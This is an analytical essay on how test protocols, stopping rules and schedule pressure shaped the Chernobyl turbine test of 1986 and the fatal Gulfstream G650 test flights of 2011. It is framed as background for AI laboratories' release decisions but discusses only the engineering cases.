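# Schedule pressure and broken test protocols: Chernobyl, flight-test crashes and AI safety testing

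## Test protocols, stopping rules and schedule pressure

On 2 April 2011, at Roswell, New Mexico, a Gulfstream crew was testing the takeoff performance of a new business jet, the G650. Gulfstream's test plan allowed the crew to miss the target speed by up to 2 knots. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the crew missed it by between 4 and 12 knots on all eleven takeoffs it completed, and the jet crashed on the twelfth, killing all four people aboard.

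People test machines because they do not fully know how the machines will behave, so some tests are dangerous, and engineers write rules to limit the danger. Several serious accidents, including the G650 crash, happened during tests whose own rules should have stopped them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a turbine test, an Airbus A330 crashed in 1994 during a test of its autopilot, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. AI laboratories face a comparable choice when testing turns up something worrying shortly before a planned release. People often explain such cases by saying that those involved were in a hurry. Judging how well the documents support that explanation in each case requires knowing what the rules were and how people departed from them.

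### What a test protocol contains

A test protocol is a written plan that states the conditions that must hold before a test starts, the steps, the limits, and who may change any of these. In aviation, the protocol usually fills several documents. Tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California, for instance, require both an approved test plan and an approved safety plan. *Test Safety Review Policy* (Air Force Test Center, 2022) sets out what the safety plan must cover, and *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) still lists that policy among the current references for testing at Edwards.

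Gulfstream's test documents for the G650 show these parts in practice. The entry conditions for takeoffs with one engine pulled back to idle were a wind of at most 10 knots and a crosswind of at most 5. A test card, which is a checklist for a single manoeuvre, listed the steps. The crew was to set the power, release the brakes, bring the right engine to idle at a stated speed, pull the control column with 60 to 65 pounds of force, and hold the nose 9 degrees above the horizon until the aircraft reached V2. This is the takeoff safety speed, which an aircraft with one engine inoperative must reach by 35 feet above the ground. The documents also set a limit, which required the crew to break off the manoeuvre if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial takeoff.

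That last item is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which people must stop or pause a test. It governs a go/no-go decision, the decision whether to start, continue or stop a test or a release. The 11-degree rule also shows that a number alone is not enough, because a usable stopping rule has to include when it applies, who is watching and who can end the run. The lead flight test engineer announced the rule at a briefing the day before, but it was not on the test cards. Gulfstream's pilots and engineers had different ideas of how long the 9-degree target and the 11-degree limit applied. Nobody in the telemetry trailer, where engineers followed the flight data from the ground, had the job of watching for the limit and calling a halt.

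The Air Force Test Center has the most elaborate rules for the remaining part of a protocol, authority to change it. A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test. A medium-risk test needs approval from the group commander, and a high-risk test from the commander of the whole centre, who may delegate that authority in writing to the commanders of the test wings. Approval for later changes is tiered in a similar way. Adding an intermediate test point as a precaution counts as a minor change. Testing beyond the approved conditions or altering a safety procedure counts as major and needs fresh approval after a review by people with no "vested interest in the successful accomplishment of the test objectives".

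Under these rules, a team that wants to reclassify a test as less risky needs approval from the authority for the original, higher risk level, so a more junior official cannot approve the downgrade. If the risk goes up, the authority for the new level must approve the change.

The military rules did not bind Gulfstream, but they are useful as a record of what experienced test organisations consider good practice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, had little or no direct role in manufacturers' developmental flights, and Gulfstream wrote the procedures for its own.

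### Build-up, and stopping on a surprise

Most hazardous testing follows a build-up approach, in which the team starts with the best understood and least hazardous condition and moves in steps towards the most hazardous. In a 2000 manual quoted by the NTSB, the US Naval Test Pilot School describes this as going "from the known to the unknown in an incremental, methodical pattern". Gulfstream ran one series of G650 tests to find the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground. It planned to start with both engines running and plenty of thrust for the aircraft's weight, then work down to lower thrust.

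The steps matter because each one checks a prediction. If the aircraft behaves as calculated at one point, the team has some reason to trust the calculation for the next. The Air Force Test Center advises that the steps may have to be smaller where no prediction exists or its validity is doubtful. It also lets a team reorder its approved test cards, but the new order must preserve the build-up.

A build-up makes a test safer only if the testers stop when a check gives an unexpected result. Otherwise, it just brings them to the hazard gradually. The Naval Test Pilot School's rule is that when a data point gives an unexpected result, or a series of points forms an unexpected trend, "evaluation stops until the results are analyzed and explained".

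The rule also covers hazards the team has not thought of, for which it cannot write specific limits. Gulfstream's hazard analysis for the one-engine takeoffs did not list a stall close to the ground or an uncommanded roll (one the pilot did not ask for), although similar events had occurred in two of the company's earlier programmes.

The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a surprise. The NTSB also cites an Air Force instruction, in an edition of 2012 and so later than the crash, which defines an unusual event as "any occurrence that warrants a safety-related pause in the test program". That is close to circular: a team that sees no reason to pause has, by this definition, seen nothing unusual. The policy of 2022 is more helpful. The Air Force Test Center there names six kinds of unexpected test event:

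- unplanned damage to the system under test or its support equipment
- exceeding a safety limit
- an unfavourable departure from what simulation or analysis predicted
- a hazard that occurs more often than anticipated
- a failure of planned safeguards that lets a hazard occur
- a hazard that occurs without its causes being fully identified or understood

If the team even suspects an event of this sort, it must put the test on hold and consult a safety officer from outside the project. If the officer confirms the event, the affected test points stay on hold, but unrelated ones may continue if the officer and the team agree. The team then amends the safety plan to describe what happened, the causes as far as it understands them, and how it plans to resume. Only the authority that approved the test, or a higher one, can restart it.

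A weakness of this procedure is that the team may account for the causes "by either analysis or hypothesis", so a plausible guess can satisfy the rule as written. The main safeguard is then the independence of the people who have to accept the guess.

The missed speeds at Roswell show a problem with stopping rules that rely on someone being surprised. Senior managers at Gulfstream had heard as early as February 2011 that V2 was coming out too high. By April another high reading can hardly have surprised anyone, yet nobody had established the cause. The Navy's wording handles this better because it keeps the test on hold until there is an explanation.

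### Four ways of departing from a protocol

Accounts of test accidents often use "broke the rules" or "cut corners" to describe at least four different things. The G650 programme included an example of each.

Skipping a step is the plainest departure from a test protocol. A 2009 Gulfstream document called for updating the target takeoff speeds with results from the minimum-speed tests before the takeoff tests began. The company flew those minimum-speed tests in November 2010, but the group that set the target speeds did not review the draft report on them until a month after the crash. This kind of departure is fairly easy to establish afterwards if there is a document that requires the step and a date on which it had not yet happened.

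Changing the plan during a test is harder to judge because some changes are legitimate. Developmental testing exists to find things out, and a protocol that nobody could adjust would be useless. For example, the Air Force Test Center allows a crew to moderately raise or lower the altitude of a test point because of weather. A change should be judged by whether it stayed inside the approved safety boundaries and whether anyone not directly involved in the test had looked at it. On the morning of the G650 crash, the crew altered its takeoff technique from run to run, pulling more gently on the column and pausing for less and less time at the 9-degree target. According to the NTSB, no member of the test team questioned the safety of the technique.

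Weakening a limit before a test leaves no violation to find afterwards. The G650 had a stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of an approaching stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft's longitudinal axis and the oncoming air, passes a critical value. In March 2011 two Gulfstream engineers raised the shaker's threshold from 85 to 90 per cent of the usable range, because activations were spoiling test runs. In the conditions of the accident flight, this cut the margin between the warning and Gulfstream's predicted stall angle from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. Engineers at a later meeting agreed to keep the new setting. Anyone checking afterwards whether the crew had respected the warning threshold would have found nothing wrong unless they compared the new setting with the old one. The vice president who co-chaired the flight test safety review board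 learned of the change only after the accident.

The fourth departure is explaining away a surprising result. The team notices the surprise and may discuss it at length, but settles on a cause that lets testing continue without checking that cause properly. The G650 had rolled without command on two earlier flights, in November 2010 and March 2011. The people involved blamed the first roll on the pilot raising the nose too far, and the second on a sideways disturbance, made worse because a system that damps such motion was switched off. Analysis after the crash showed that the wing had stalled both times. In March the lead flight test engineer had worried about a stall, but he and the senior test pilot dropped the idea because the angle of attack had stayed below the predicted stall angle, in effect using the prediction to dismiss the evidence against it.

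One such departure can make another more likely. The March roll came a week after the change to the stick shaker, and the angle of attack peaked at about 86 per cent of the usable range. At the old threshold of 85 per cent, the shaker would probably have gone off, and the stall would have been much harder to dismiss.

They also require different evidence. A missing step or a lowered limit leaves traces in dated documents. Explaining away happens largely in conversation, so an investigator needs interviews or recordings. The investigator also needs a technical analysis showing that the accepted explanation was wrong, and documents showing that the team could have checked it and did not, since honest and careful people get causes wrong too.

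### Schedule pressure, and what would count as evidence of it

Schedule pressure occurs when a deadline or the consequences of delay influence the people who decide whether a test or release goes ahead. Practically every large test programme has a deadline, including the many that end without an accident, so finding one after a crash is very weak evidence of schedule pressure. Considering time is not improper in itself. The Air Force Test Center defines risk management as improving safety within the constraints of effectiveness, time and cost.

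Testers have long believed that deadlines corrupt testing. *T&E Guidelines for Aircraft Systems*, a checklist for US military aircraft programmes, attributes serious past errors to financial and time pressures that "forced competent managers to compromise on their principles". It adds that short cuts in testing take more time and money than they save. This is plausible, but "forced" is a strong word, because somebody still made each decision. Such a general statement also cannot show why a particular person made a particular decision.

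According to the NTSB, intense schedule pressure can lead to biased decisions, short cuts and errors, but robust procedures can offset this tendency and catch the errors that still occur. On this view, deadlines cause harm in combination with weak procedures, so it would be a mistake to look for an accident caused by a deadline alone.

A reasonable standard of evidence for schedule pressure has three parts:

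1. a documented deadline or cost of delay
2. a documented departure from the protocol, or a documented weakening of a check
3. evidence connecting the two

Most claims about haste run into trouble on the third part. Good evidence would be a message or testimony in which someone who made the decision gives time as the reason. A finding by investigators who interviewed the people involved also counts for a lot, though it is still a judgement. The fact that a departure from the protocol saved time is weaker evidence, and the fact that it came shortly before a deadline is weaker still.

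Motives other than schedule pressure can produce the same behaviour. Gulfstream had promised that the G650 could take off within 6,000 feet, and it needed the low V2 speeds to keep that promise. A crew straining to reach those speeds might have been motivated more by the performance guarantee than by the schedule. The two motives are hard to separate, because questioning the speeds would have both endangered the guarantee and taken time.

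The third part requires only some sign that the deadline influenced the decision. It does not require proof that a looser schedule would have prevented the accident, which is usually impossible to know. A case without such a sign remains open, because people often convey schedule pressure without writing it down, and investigators do not always ask about it.

Of the accidents and AI releases, the G650 case meets this standard best, because the NTSB examined whether schedule pressure contributed to the key errors and found that it "likely" did. Gulfstream denied that the pressure was a contributing factor, but conceded that an "ambitious" test schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. In the other accidents, the link between the deadline and the decision is less certain.

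## Chernobyl 1986: how the turbine test was planned and changed

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, a test of a safety feature ended in the destruction of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. Engineers wanted to know whether the plant could keep its coolant pumps running in the first moments of a power cut.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, gives the most detailed account of the test. A group of advisers to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote it to correct their *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), which they had drafted in about a week, relying heavily on what Soviet experts told them at a meeting in Vienna. The 1992 volume also reprints two Soviet studies from 1991, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg for the Soviet nuclear regulator and the other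 by a working group under A. A. Abagyan. Abagyan's group included the directors of institutes responsible for the reactor's design, so it had a stake in who was blamed.

### What the test was for

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so water has to keep flowing through the core. Chernobyl's designers had to plan for a large pipe breaking just as the plant lost its connection to the grid. Diesel generators would then power the pumps, but they needed time to start.

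Unit 4's emergency core cooling system covered the gap with three fast-acting subsystems. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine that published a detailed defence of the operators, two of these used compressed gas to push water into the core. The third depended on a turbine. When a turbine loses its steam, its heavy rotor slows gradually, and the attached generator keeps producing some electricity. This "rundown" current was supposed to drive feedwater pumps until the diesels and three slower cooling subsystems took over.

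The reactor's chief design organisation proposed the idea in 1976, and it became part of the design of plants with this reactor type, the RBMK. Shteynberg's commission considered that it should be tested before a reactor enters service. But Unit 4 started operating in December 1983 without this test, which was therefore more than two years overdue by 1986.

Engineers had already run the test at Unit 3 in 1982 and found that the generator could not deliver the necessary current for long enough. The weak point was the excitation system, which powers the rotor's magnets and so controls the generator's voltage. They ran further tests with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. These evidently did not solve the problem, because a writer defending the operators in Nuclear Engineering International calls the earlier results unsatisfactory and says that the equipment still needed finishing touches.

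The test also became more ambitious over the years. In 1982 and 1984 the engineers connected one main circulating pump on each side of the reactor to the slowing turbine, and in 1985 and 1986 they planned to connect two on each side. From 1984 the programme required staff to close valves by hand to isolate the emergency core cooling system and keep its water out of the reactor circuit. Two years in the programme may have made this step look more routine than it was by 1986.

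### Who approved the programme

The 1986 programme was the Chernobyl plant's own document, and the plant's Chief Engineer authorised the isolation of the emergency cooling. Shteynberg's commission thought it a mistake to treat the test as a purely electrical one, since it changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with the reactor's protection. In the commission's view, four outside bodies should have approved it:

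- the Kurchatov Institute, which was the reactor's scientific manager
- the Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, its chief design organisation
- Gidroproekt, the general designer of the plant
- the regulator

The complaint implies they had not approved it. At least Gidroproekt knew of the idea, because its representatives had taken part in the 1982 test.

It is less clear whether the plant broke a rule by going ahead alone. The commission found that the two national regulations in force did not require the plant's managers to seek approval from these bodies. Abagyan's group pointed to the plant's own operating procedures, which required outside clearance for programmes involving devices that the reactor design did not cover, and clearance from the regulator for any change that could affect nuclear safety. Both groups may be right, since they cite different documents.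 The answer then depends on whether the rundown test counted as a change that could affect nuclear safety, and people who regarded it as electrical work would have had little reason to think so.

The omission was potentially serious because the chief design organisation had known since at least 1984 that the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power when they were supposed to cut it. Chernobyl's operators did not understand this danger. Consultation might not have revealed it, though, because many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

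Opinions differ on the quality of the programme. The IAEA group's 1986 report cited "improper written test procedures from the safety point of view". Shteynberg's commission found the safety measures not entirely satisfactory, but thought that the programme and the standing operating rules together gave a sufficient basis for a safe test. It concluded that the real problem was that the people who wrote the programme did not know how the reactor would behave under the planned conditions.

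The operators' defender concedes that the section on safety measures "did look blank", but says that the measures appeared elsewhere in the programme, as preparatory work. This is a reasonable answer for precautions taken in advance, but it does not cover what staff should do if the reactor failed to reach the planned conditions. None of these descriptions of the programme mentions a rule for stopping the test in that case.

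### 25 April: the delay

The plan was to run the test while Unit 4 was powering down for scheduled maintenance. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat, written MW(th) to distinguish it from electrical output. The crew began to reduce power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached 1,600 MW(th), half power, at 03:47. Staff spent much of the morning measuring vibrations in the two turbines.

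During these hours the operating reactivity margin (ORM) fell. The ORM is the control capacity of the rods inserted in the reactor, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. Under the standing procedures, the crew needed the Chief Engineer's authorisation to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down immediately at 15. At 07:10 the computer calculated an ORM of 13.2 rods.

Shteynberg's commission concluded that the reactor ran below the minimum margin from about 07:00 until 13:30, and assumed the staff knew they were breaking the rule. The operators' defender in Nuclear Engineering International replies that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, and that the true margin was at least 15. The commission accepted that the computer's figure was unreliable, and noted that the procedures contained no instructions for such a situation.

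The rule set a clear numerical limit for the margin, but the control room had no gauge for it. Operators had to work it out from the rod positions or ask a computer and wait several minutes. The commission did not think the morning's low margin caused the accident, but the same problem returned that night.

At 13:05 the crew disconnected one of the two turbines. At 14:00 staff isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the programme specified. At the same time, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to postpone the test and keep generating, because another power station was late starting up. At about 23:00 the controller allowed the power reduction to continue, and the crew resumed it at 23:10.

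The emergency cooling stayed isolated throughout the wait. The IAEA group criticised the plant for running at half power for "approximately 11 hours" with this system out of action, but by the plant's own times this lasted 9 hours and 10 minutes, from 14:00 to 23:10. The figure of 11 hours fits the whole period from the isolation of the cooling to the start of the test, which was 11 hours and 23 minutes, but the reactor was below half power for about the last two hours.

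The correction barely weakens the criticism. Once power reduction resumed, the crew took 2 hours and 13 minutes to start the test, even with a serious interruption. If the grid had not requested a delay, the emergency cooling would probably have been unavailable for about as long. The delay extended this to more than 11 hours, and staff could have reopened the valves while they waited.

### 26 April: from midnight to the shutdown button

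The delay also moved the test into the night shift, which took over at midnight with the reactor at about 760 MW(th) and a margin of 24 rods. The programme prescribed 700 MW(th) for the test. According to the operators' defender, the plan was to take the electrical load off the remaining generator and leave the reactor's power where it was, but staff continued to reduce power, "apparently following a disagreement" between the unit shift foreman and the plant foreman. This is one partisan, hedged account, but the recorded power levels confirm that the crew went below 700 MW(th). The reactor was at 720 MW(th) at 00:05 and at about 500 by 00:28.

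At 00:28, while the crew was transferring the reactor from local to global automatic power control, power collapsed to about 30 MW(th), roughly 1 per cent of full power. In 1986 the IAEA group attributed the collapse to operator error, but by 1992 it no longer thought there had been an operator error as such. A. S. Dyatlov, formerly the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, had told the group that the control system was not working properly. Shteynberg's commission called the cause unknown in one passage, but in another it faulted the senior reactor control engineer for failing to correct an imbalance in the controls quickly enough.

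After four or five minutes the crew began to raise the power again, which a standing rule may have forbidden. After a "short term shutdown" from below half power, staff could raise power only if the margin beforehand had been at least 30 rods, and at midnight it had been 24. But the procedures defined such a shutdown as a reduction of power "to zero" without specifying which measure of power they meant. The recorder for neutron power, which tracks the chain reaction, showed zero for about five minutes, while thermal power stayed at around 30 MW. The crew broke the rule if it referred to neutron power, but was free to continue if it referred to thermal power, which had only been partially reduced. The commission said it could not reach a final conclusion.

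Recovery was difficult because xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. The crew compensated by withdrawing more control rods. By about 01:00 they had stabilised the reactor at 200 MW(th), less than a third of the planned level, and the power went no higher.

Staff meanwhile continued preparing for the test. At 00:41 they disconnected the remaining turbine from the grid to measure its vibrations as part of a different test programme. At about 00:43 they blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines were off. They started the seventh and eighth main circulating pumps at 01:03 and 01:07.

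At 01:22:30 the plant's computer stored a set of reactor readings. After the accident, specialists at the Smolensk nuclear plant used them to calculate an operating reactivity margin of about 8 rods, below the 15 at which the crew had to shut down the reactor. Nobody in the Chernobyl control room had this figure at the time.

The test began at 01:23:04, when staff closed the valves that fed steam to the turbine. Four of the eight pumps were then running on power from the slowing generator. Shteynberg's commission found that for about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected limits and there was no reason to intervene. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later the instruments registered a runaway rise in power, which the shutdown rods probably made worse, and the reactor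 exploded within seconds.

### What the rules required, permitted and forbade

The test programme and the plant's standing procedures both applied that night, and an action could comply with one but depart from the other. The table sets out both, using the findings of the IAEA group and Shteynberg's commission. A dash means the investigators judged the item only against the standing procedures.

| Item | Test programme | What staff did | Status under the standing rules of 1986 |
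|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power during the test | 700 MW(th) | About 200 MW(th) | Permitted |
| Raising power after the fall to 30 MW(th) | Not foreseen | Raised it to 200 MW(th) | Unclear: forbidden if the fall counted as a shutdown |
| Operating reactivity margin | – | About 8 rods just before the test | Forbidden: shutdown required at 15 |
| Main circulating pumps | Eight running, four of them on the slowing turbine | The same | Permitted |
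| Flow through each pump | – | Up to 7,500 cubic metres an hour in some pumps | Forbidden: limit of 6,500 to 7,000 at low feedwater flow |
| Emergency core cooling | Isolated | Isolated at 14:00 on 25 April | Permitted with the Chief Engineer's authorisation, according to the IAEA group; forbidden, according to the commission |
| Duration of half-power running with cooling isolated | None planned | 9 hours 10 minutes | Doubtful: the authorisation was for the test |
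| Shutdown signal when both turbines are off | Blocked | Blocked at about 00:43 | Required at low power |
| Shutdown signal for low water in the steam drums | – | Left at the lower of two settings | Forbidden, though the lower setting still worked |
| Steam pressure at which the turbine trips | – | Lowered from 55 to 50 kg/cm² | Permitted |
| Turbine vibration measurements | Not included | Carried out from 00:41 | No breach found |

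The entry for reactor power contradicts the early accounts most. The IAEA group's 1986 report said the operating procedures restricted operation below 700 MW(th), which Soviet experts had told the group's members in the week after the Vienna meeting. The group withdrew the claim in 1992. Nothing in the design, regulations or operating instructions prohibited sustained operation at lower power. The standing procedures required staff to reduce power to 200 to 300 MW(th) after certain disturbances, and set no limit on how long the reactor could run at the minimum controllable level. A lower limit of 700 MW(th) for steady operation came in only after the accident, though the group said there should have been one all along.

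The IAEA group also withdrew its statement that isolating the emergency cooling had violated procedures. The plant's rules allowed the Chief Engineer to authorise the isolation, and he had done so. Shteynberg's commission still listed it as a violation, citing a clause that required the system to be ready once the reactor circuit was hotter than 100°C. The group's reading seems better, since that clause dealt with heating the circuit after a maintenance outage. Both bodies agreed that the isolation had no effect on how the accident started or developed, but the group still considered the length of time the system was isolated a sign of a poor attitude to safety.

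Three fairly clear breaches of the standing rules remain: the low margin, the excessive flow in some pumps and the water-level setting. There is a strong case that the low margin contributed to the disaster, because it meant that most of the control rods were withdrawn, and inserting them from that position could briefly raise the power. There is no comparable case for the other two breaches, and the crew had no current reading of the margin. The argument that haste led the staff to break rules therefore has fewer breaches to support it than the 1986 account suggested.

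### The decision to test at 200 MW(th)

When the crew could not get the reactor back to 700 MW(th), they went ahead with the test at 200. No standing rule prohibited this, but it drew the IAEA group's harshest criticism. "Most reprehensibly", the group wrote, the crew deliberately made unapproved changes to the test procedure on the spot, although they knew that the plant was in a very different condition from the one intended.

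A writer defending the operators in Nuclear Engineering International argues that 200 MW(th) was enough for the test and that no instruction forbade it. Both points may well be true. Shteynberg's commission also found that nobody could blame the staff for running the reactor below 700 MW(th), although it counted running the test at that power as a departure from the programme.

But the first point concerns only whether the test would yield useful measurements of the generator, not whether the reactor was safe in its new state. The second has a similar weakness. The standing procedures covered reactor operation in general, so they were not evidence that anyone had examined this combination of low power, withdrawn rods and eight running pumps. The programme at least specified a condition that people had considered in advance, even if not well enough.

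The IAEA group also stressed that the staff settled for 200 MW(th) because they could not raise the power to the level they wanted, not because 200 MW(th) suited the test better. The earlier hours at half power and the fall to almost nothing had made the power hard to raise and the reactor highly unstable. The staff treated the difficulty in raising power as an obstacle to the test, when it was a warning about the state of the core. Nobody sought the fresh, independent approval that the US Air Force Test Center now requires for such a change.

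Calling off the test might not have saved the reactor. Shteynberg's commission thought it likely that any use of the emergency shutdown system from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. It also thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW(th), but warned that nobody had yet done the necessary calculations. The case against continuing the test does not depend on either estimate, because the staff did not know about the fault in the shutdown system and had to judge by what they could see.

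The operating staff could see that the planned test was no longer possible. The IAEA group believed that tests should stop at that point while people evaluate any proposed change through a process planned in advance. It concluded that the staff "did not stop and think". They spent the 55 minutes between the loss of power at 00:28 and the start of the test raising the power as far as they could, starting the extra pumps and finishing the preparations.

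## Gulfstream G650, 2011: testing towards a speed the aircraft could not reach

Gulfstream's team at Roswell held on to a planned takeoff speed that the G650 could not meet, and kept changing how they flew the aircraft to try to meet it. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake at Chernobyl, where the crew could not reach the planned reactor power and ran the test anyway at lower power.

### V2, stall and the stick shaker

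An aircraft passes through several named speeds as it takes off. V1, the decision speed, is the highest speed at which the pilot can start to brake after an engine failure and still stop in the distance available. At VR, the rotation speed, the pilot pulls the control column to raise the nose. The wheels leave the runway at VLOF, the liftoff speed, and the aircraft should reach V2 by a height of 35 feet. *Crash During Test Flight* (Weener, 2013), a talk by an NTSB board member to Boeing's test staff, explains that at V2 an aircraft with a failed engine should be clear of a stall, controllable and able to climb steeply enough.

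The G650 was too fast at 35 feet, and gaining the extra speed took extra runway. A higher V2 therefore threatened to restrict customers to longer runways. The promised takeoff distance of 6,000 feet, plus or minus 8 per cent, applied at sea level, at a weight of 99,600 pounds and with the wing flaps at 20 degrees, the standard setting. It did not cover the 10-degree setting, used at high or hot airports, which the crew was testing when the aircraft crashed.

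A slower takeoff brings the wing closer to a stall. Lift depends on both speed and angle of attack, so at a lower speed the pilot has to raise the nose further to support the same weight. Beyond the critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing and lift falls. If one wing stalls before the other, the aircraft rolls towards the stalled side.

Within about a wingspan of the runway, roughly 100 feet for the G650, ground effect gives the wing more lift and less drag at a given angle of attack. But it also makes the wing stall at a smaller angle, so an angle that is safe at altitude can be too large at liftoff.

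Gulfstream planned to protect the finished aircraft with an automatic limit on the angle of attack, but disabled it for the takeoff tests because the software was not ready. The remaining protections were the stick shaker and the pitch limit indicator, a mark on the cockpit display that showed the nose angle at which the shaker would start. *A Tragic First* (Howard and Donovan), a presentation by a Gulfstream pilot and a flight test engineer, calls the shaker the "hard limit" of these tests. Gulfstream had set both devices from the stall angle in free air, without correcting for ground effect, so a pilot could stay within their limits and still stall just above the runway.

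### The error in the target speeds

Gulfstream's 2009 document on the takeoff tests described a sound method for setting takeoff speeds. Engineers would start from the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground and work forward to V2, adding increments for rotation and liftoff. The resulting V2 is based on what the aircraft can do, but it must also meet a legal minimum, which is a multiple of the stall speed.

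When the engineers calculated V2 forward from the rotation speed for the GIV, a Gulfstream jet certified in 1987, the result was slightly below the legal minimum of 1.2 times the stall speed. They therefore used the minimum as V2 and worked backwards to the liftoff and rotation speeds. For the G650, they started from the legal minimum again, assuming that a forward calculation would also give a lower V2.

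However, the FAA had changed the rule in December 2002. It now required manufacturers to use a reference speed no lower than the slowest speed at which the wing can support the aircraft's weight, and it set the minimum V2 at 1.13 times the reference speed. For the G650, working forward would have given a V2 above this minimum. Gulfstream had assumed the aircraft could achieve the lowest V2 the rule allowed. According to the NTSB, the company might have discovered the error if it had checked this assumption against its own minimum-speed tests.

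Working backwards introduced another error, because the engineers took the gaps between the speeds from an earlier jet, the G550. Between liftoff and 35 feet, the G650's speed increased by more than the G550-based figure, so a crew that lifted off exactly at the target speed would still exceed V2.

A late precaution made the problem worse. On 27 March 2011, six days before the crash, the lead flight test engineer asked to lower the target nose angle from 10 degrees to 9 for takeoffs with 10 degrees of flap, partly to stay below the angles at which the G650 had twice rolled without command. The company's principal engineer for airplane performance agreed. With the nose lower, the wing needs more speed to lift the aircraft, about 4 knots more as the principal engineer later calculated, but neither man thought to raise the takeoff speeds. The aircraft would now leave the ground at roughly the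 speed it was supposed to have at 35 feet. The principal engineer said afterwards that this gave the pilot "an almost impossible task".

After the accident, Gulfstream recalculated the speeds for the conditions of the final takeoff and got a V2 of 150 knots. The crew had been aiming for 135. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at the same angle of attack a wing produces about 19 per cent less lift at 135 knots than at 150.

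Showing beforehand that one target speed was out of reach would have taken much less work than Gulfstream's new simulation. Howard and Donovan report that the company spent eight months developing the simulation and that the final speeds took at least 125,000 runs, but those runs covered every combination of weight, altitude and temperature in which the G650 might operate. The NTSB suggests that even an analysis using geometrical diagrams of the takeoff could have been enough. It also thought Gulfstream's existing simulator was probably good enough, although the G650 project test pilot considered it too inaccurate.

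Instead, the company tried to solve the problem with piloting technique. On 13 February 2011 a crew made seven takeoffs at Birmingham, Alabama, reducing power on both engines together to simulate an engine failure more safely. An abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the column worked best, but the aircraft was still about 3 knots too fast, outside the 2-knot tolerance. That pull was already at the federal limit of 75 pounds, and the rules also required a takeoff that crews of average skill could repeat.

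During the Birmingham tests, seven weeks before the crash, the lead flight test engineer remarked that pulling harder would only make matters worse. The test pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". Raising V2 was the right answer, but the NTSB found that Gulfstream never formally considered it.

### Flights 88 and 132

By then, the G650 had stalled once near the ground. On 16 November 2010, during flight 88, a crew was measuring the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the runway. The pilot, who was later captain on the accident flight, had taken part in such tests on the G650 but was flying one for the first time. He raised the nose faster than he expected and overshot the target angle by 3 degrees. Immediately after liftoff, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the column forward, and the aircraft recovered without touching the ground.

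The team repeated the test immediately, and it went well. They blamed the pilot for having raised the nose too far the first time, and decided in an informal discussion that pilots should in future build up to the test gradually. Gulfstream added this to its hazard analysis. Later that month the pilot presented the data to colleagues, including a peak angle of attack of 11.5 degrees. The predicted stall angle near the ground was 12.2 degrees, and nobody at the briefing considered whether the wing had stalled at a lower angle than predicted.

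The aircraft rolled again on 14 March 2011, during flight 132, this time in a takeoff with the right engine at idle. The pilot flying, who was later the co-pilot on the accident flight, was trying to copy the abrupt pull he had watched at Birmingham. The nose reached 12 degrees about half a second after liftoff, 3 degrees above the target. A second later the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right, and the other pilot again pushed the nose down in time.

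While still in the cockpit, the two pilots correctly attributed the roll to a stall, caused by raising the nose too early and too far. The lead flight test engineer also suspected a stall, but he dropped the idea because the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, and the predicted angle for a stall near the ground was at least 13. He and the senior test pilot instead blamed a sideways disturbance, and they stopped engine-out takeoffs until the yaw damper, which suppresses such motion, was back in service.

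The figure of 13 degrees is puzzling because, according to the NTSB, the free-air stall angle for that flight was 14.2 degrees and Gulfstream was then subtracting 2 degrees for ground effect. That gives a predicted stall angle of 12.2 degrees, which the aircraft had come within 0.7 degrees of reaching, rather than 1.5. The smaller gap might have made the stall explanation harder to dismiss, though someone would still have had to doubt the prediction.

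After the crash, Gulfstream and the NTSB calculated that the right outer wing had stalled at an angle of attack of 11.6 degrees on flight 88 and 11 degrees on flight 132. The NTSB estimated from these flights that ground effect had lowered the stall angle by up to about 3.5 degrees. Gulfstream therefore had the data it needed to correct its prediction before the crash.

Howard and Donovan point out that Gulfstream's team reviewed both events, identified what it took to be the root cause and acted on it. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, therefore went too far when it reported in *NTSB faults Gulfstream for G650 test crash* that the company "ignored warning signs". Howard and Donovan do concede that nobody saw the value of the aerodynamic data until after the accident.

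The reviews were weak because they treated "over-rotation", raising the nose too far, as a complete explanation. Over-rotation can cause a stall, as a Gulfstream aerodynamicist later told investigators. It explained the high angle of attack, but not why the aircraft rolled at an angle that was predicted to be safe.

### How Gulfstream had treated earlier rolls

Gulfstream had investigated similar events much more thoroughly on its previous aircraft. During a minimum-speed takeoff test of the GIV, the aircraft stalled before its stall protection operated, rolled sharply and struck the runway with its right wingtip. Gulfstream found that the wing had stalled in ground effect, at an angle of attack 2 degrees lower than in free air. Its engineers also studied how the airflow separated from the wing and developed devices to slow the spread of separation.

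The GV, certified in 1997, rolled more than 20 degrees to the right just after liftoff in the same kind of test. Gulfstream analysed the event in two reports, one using a computer model, and concluded that the main cause was a crosswind acting on the aircraft at very low speed. So the company did not always find a stall when it looked for one. In both investigations, engineers tested the possible causes against the physics of the event.

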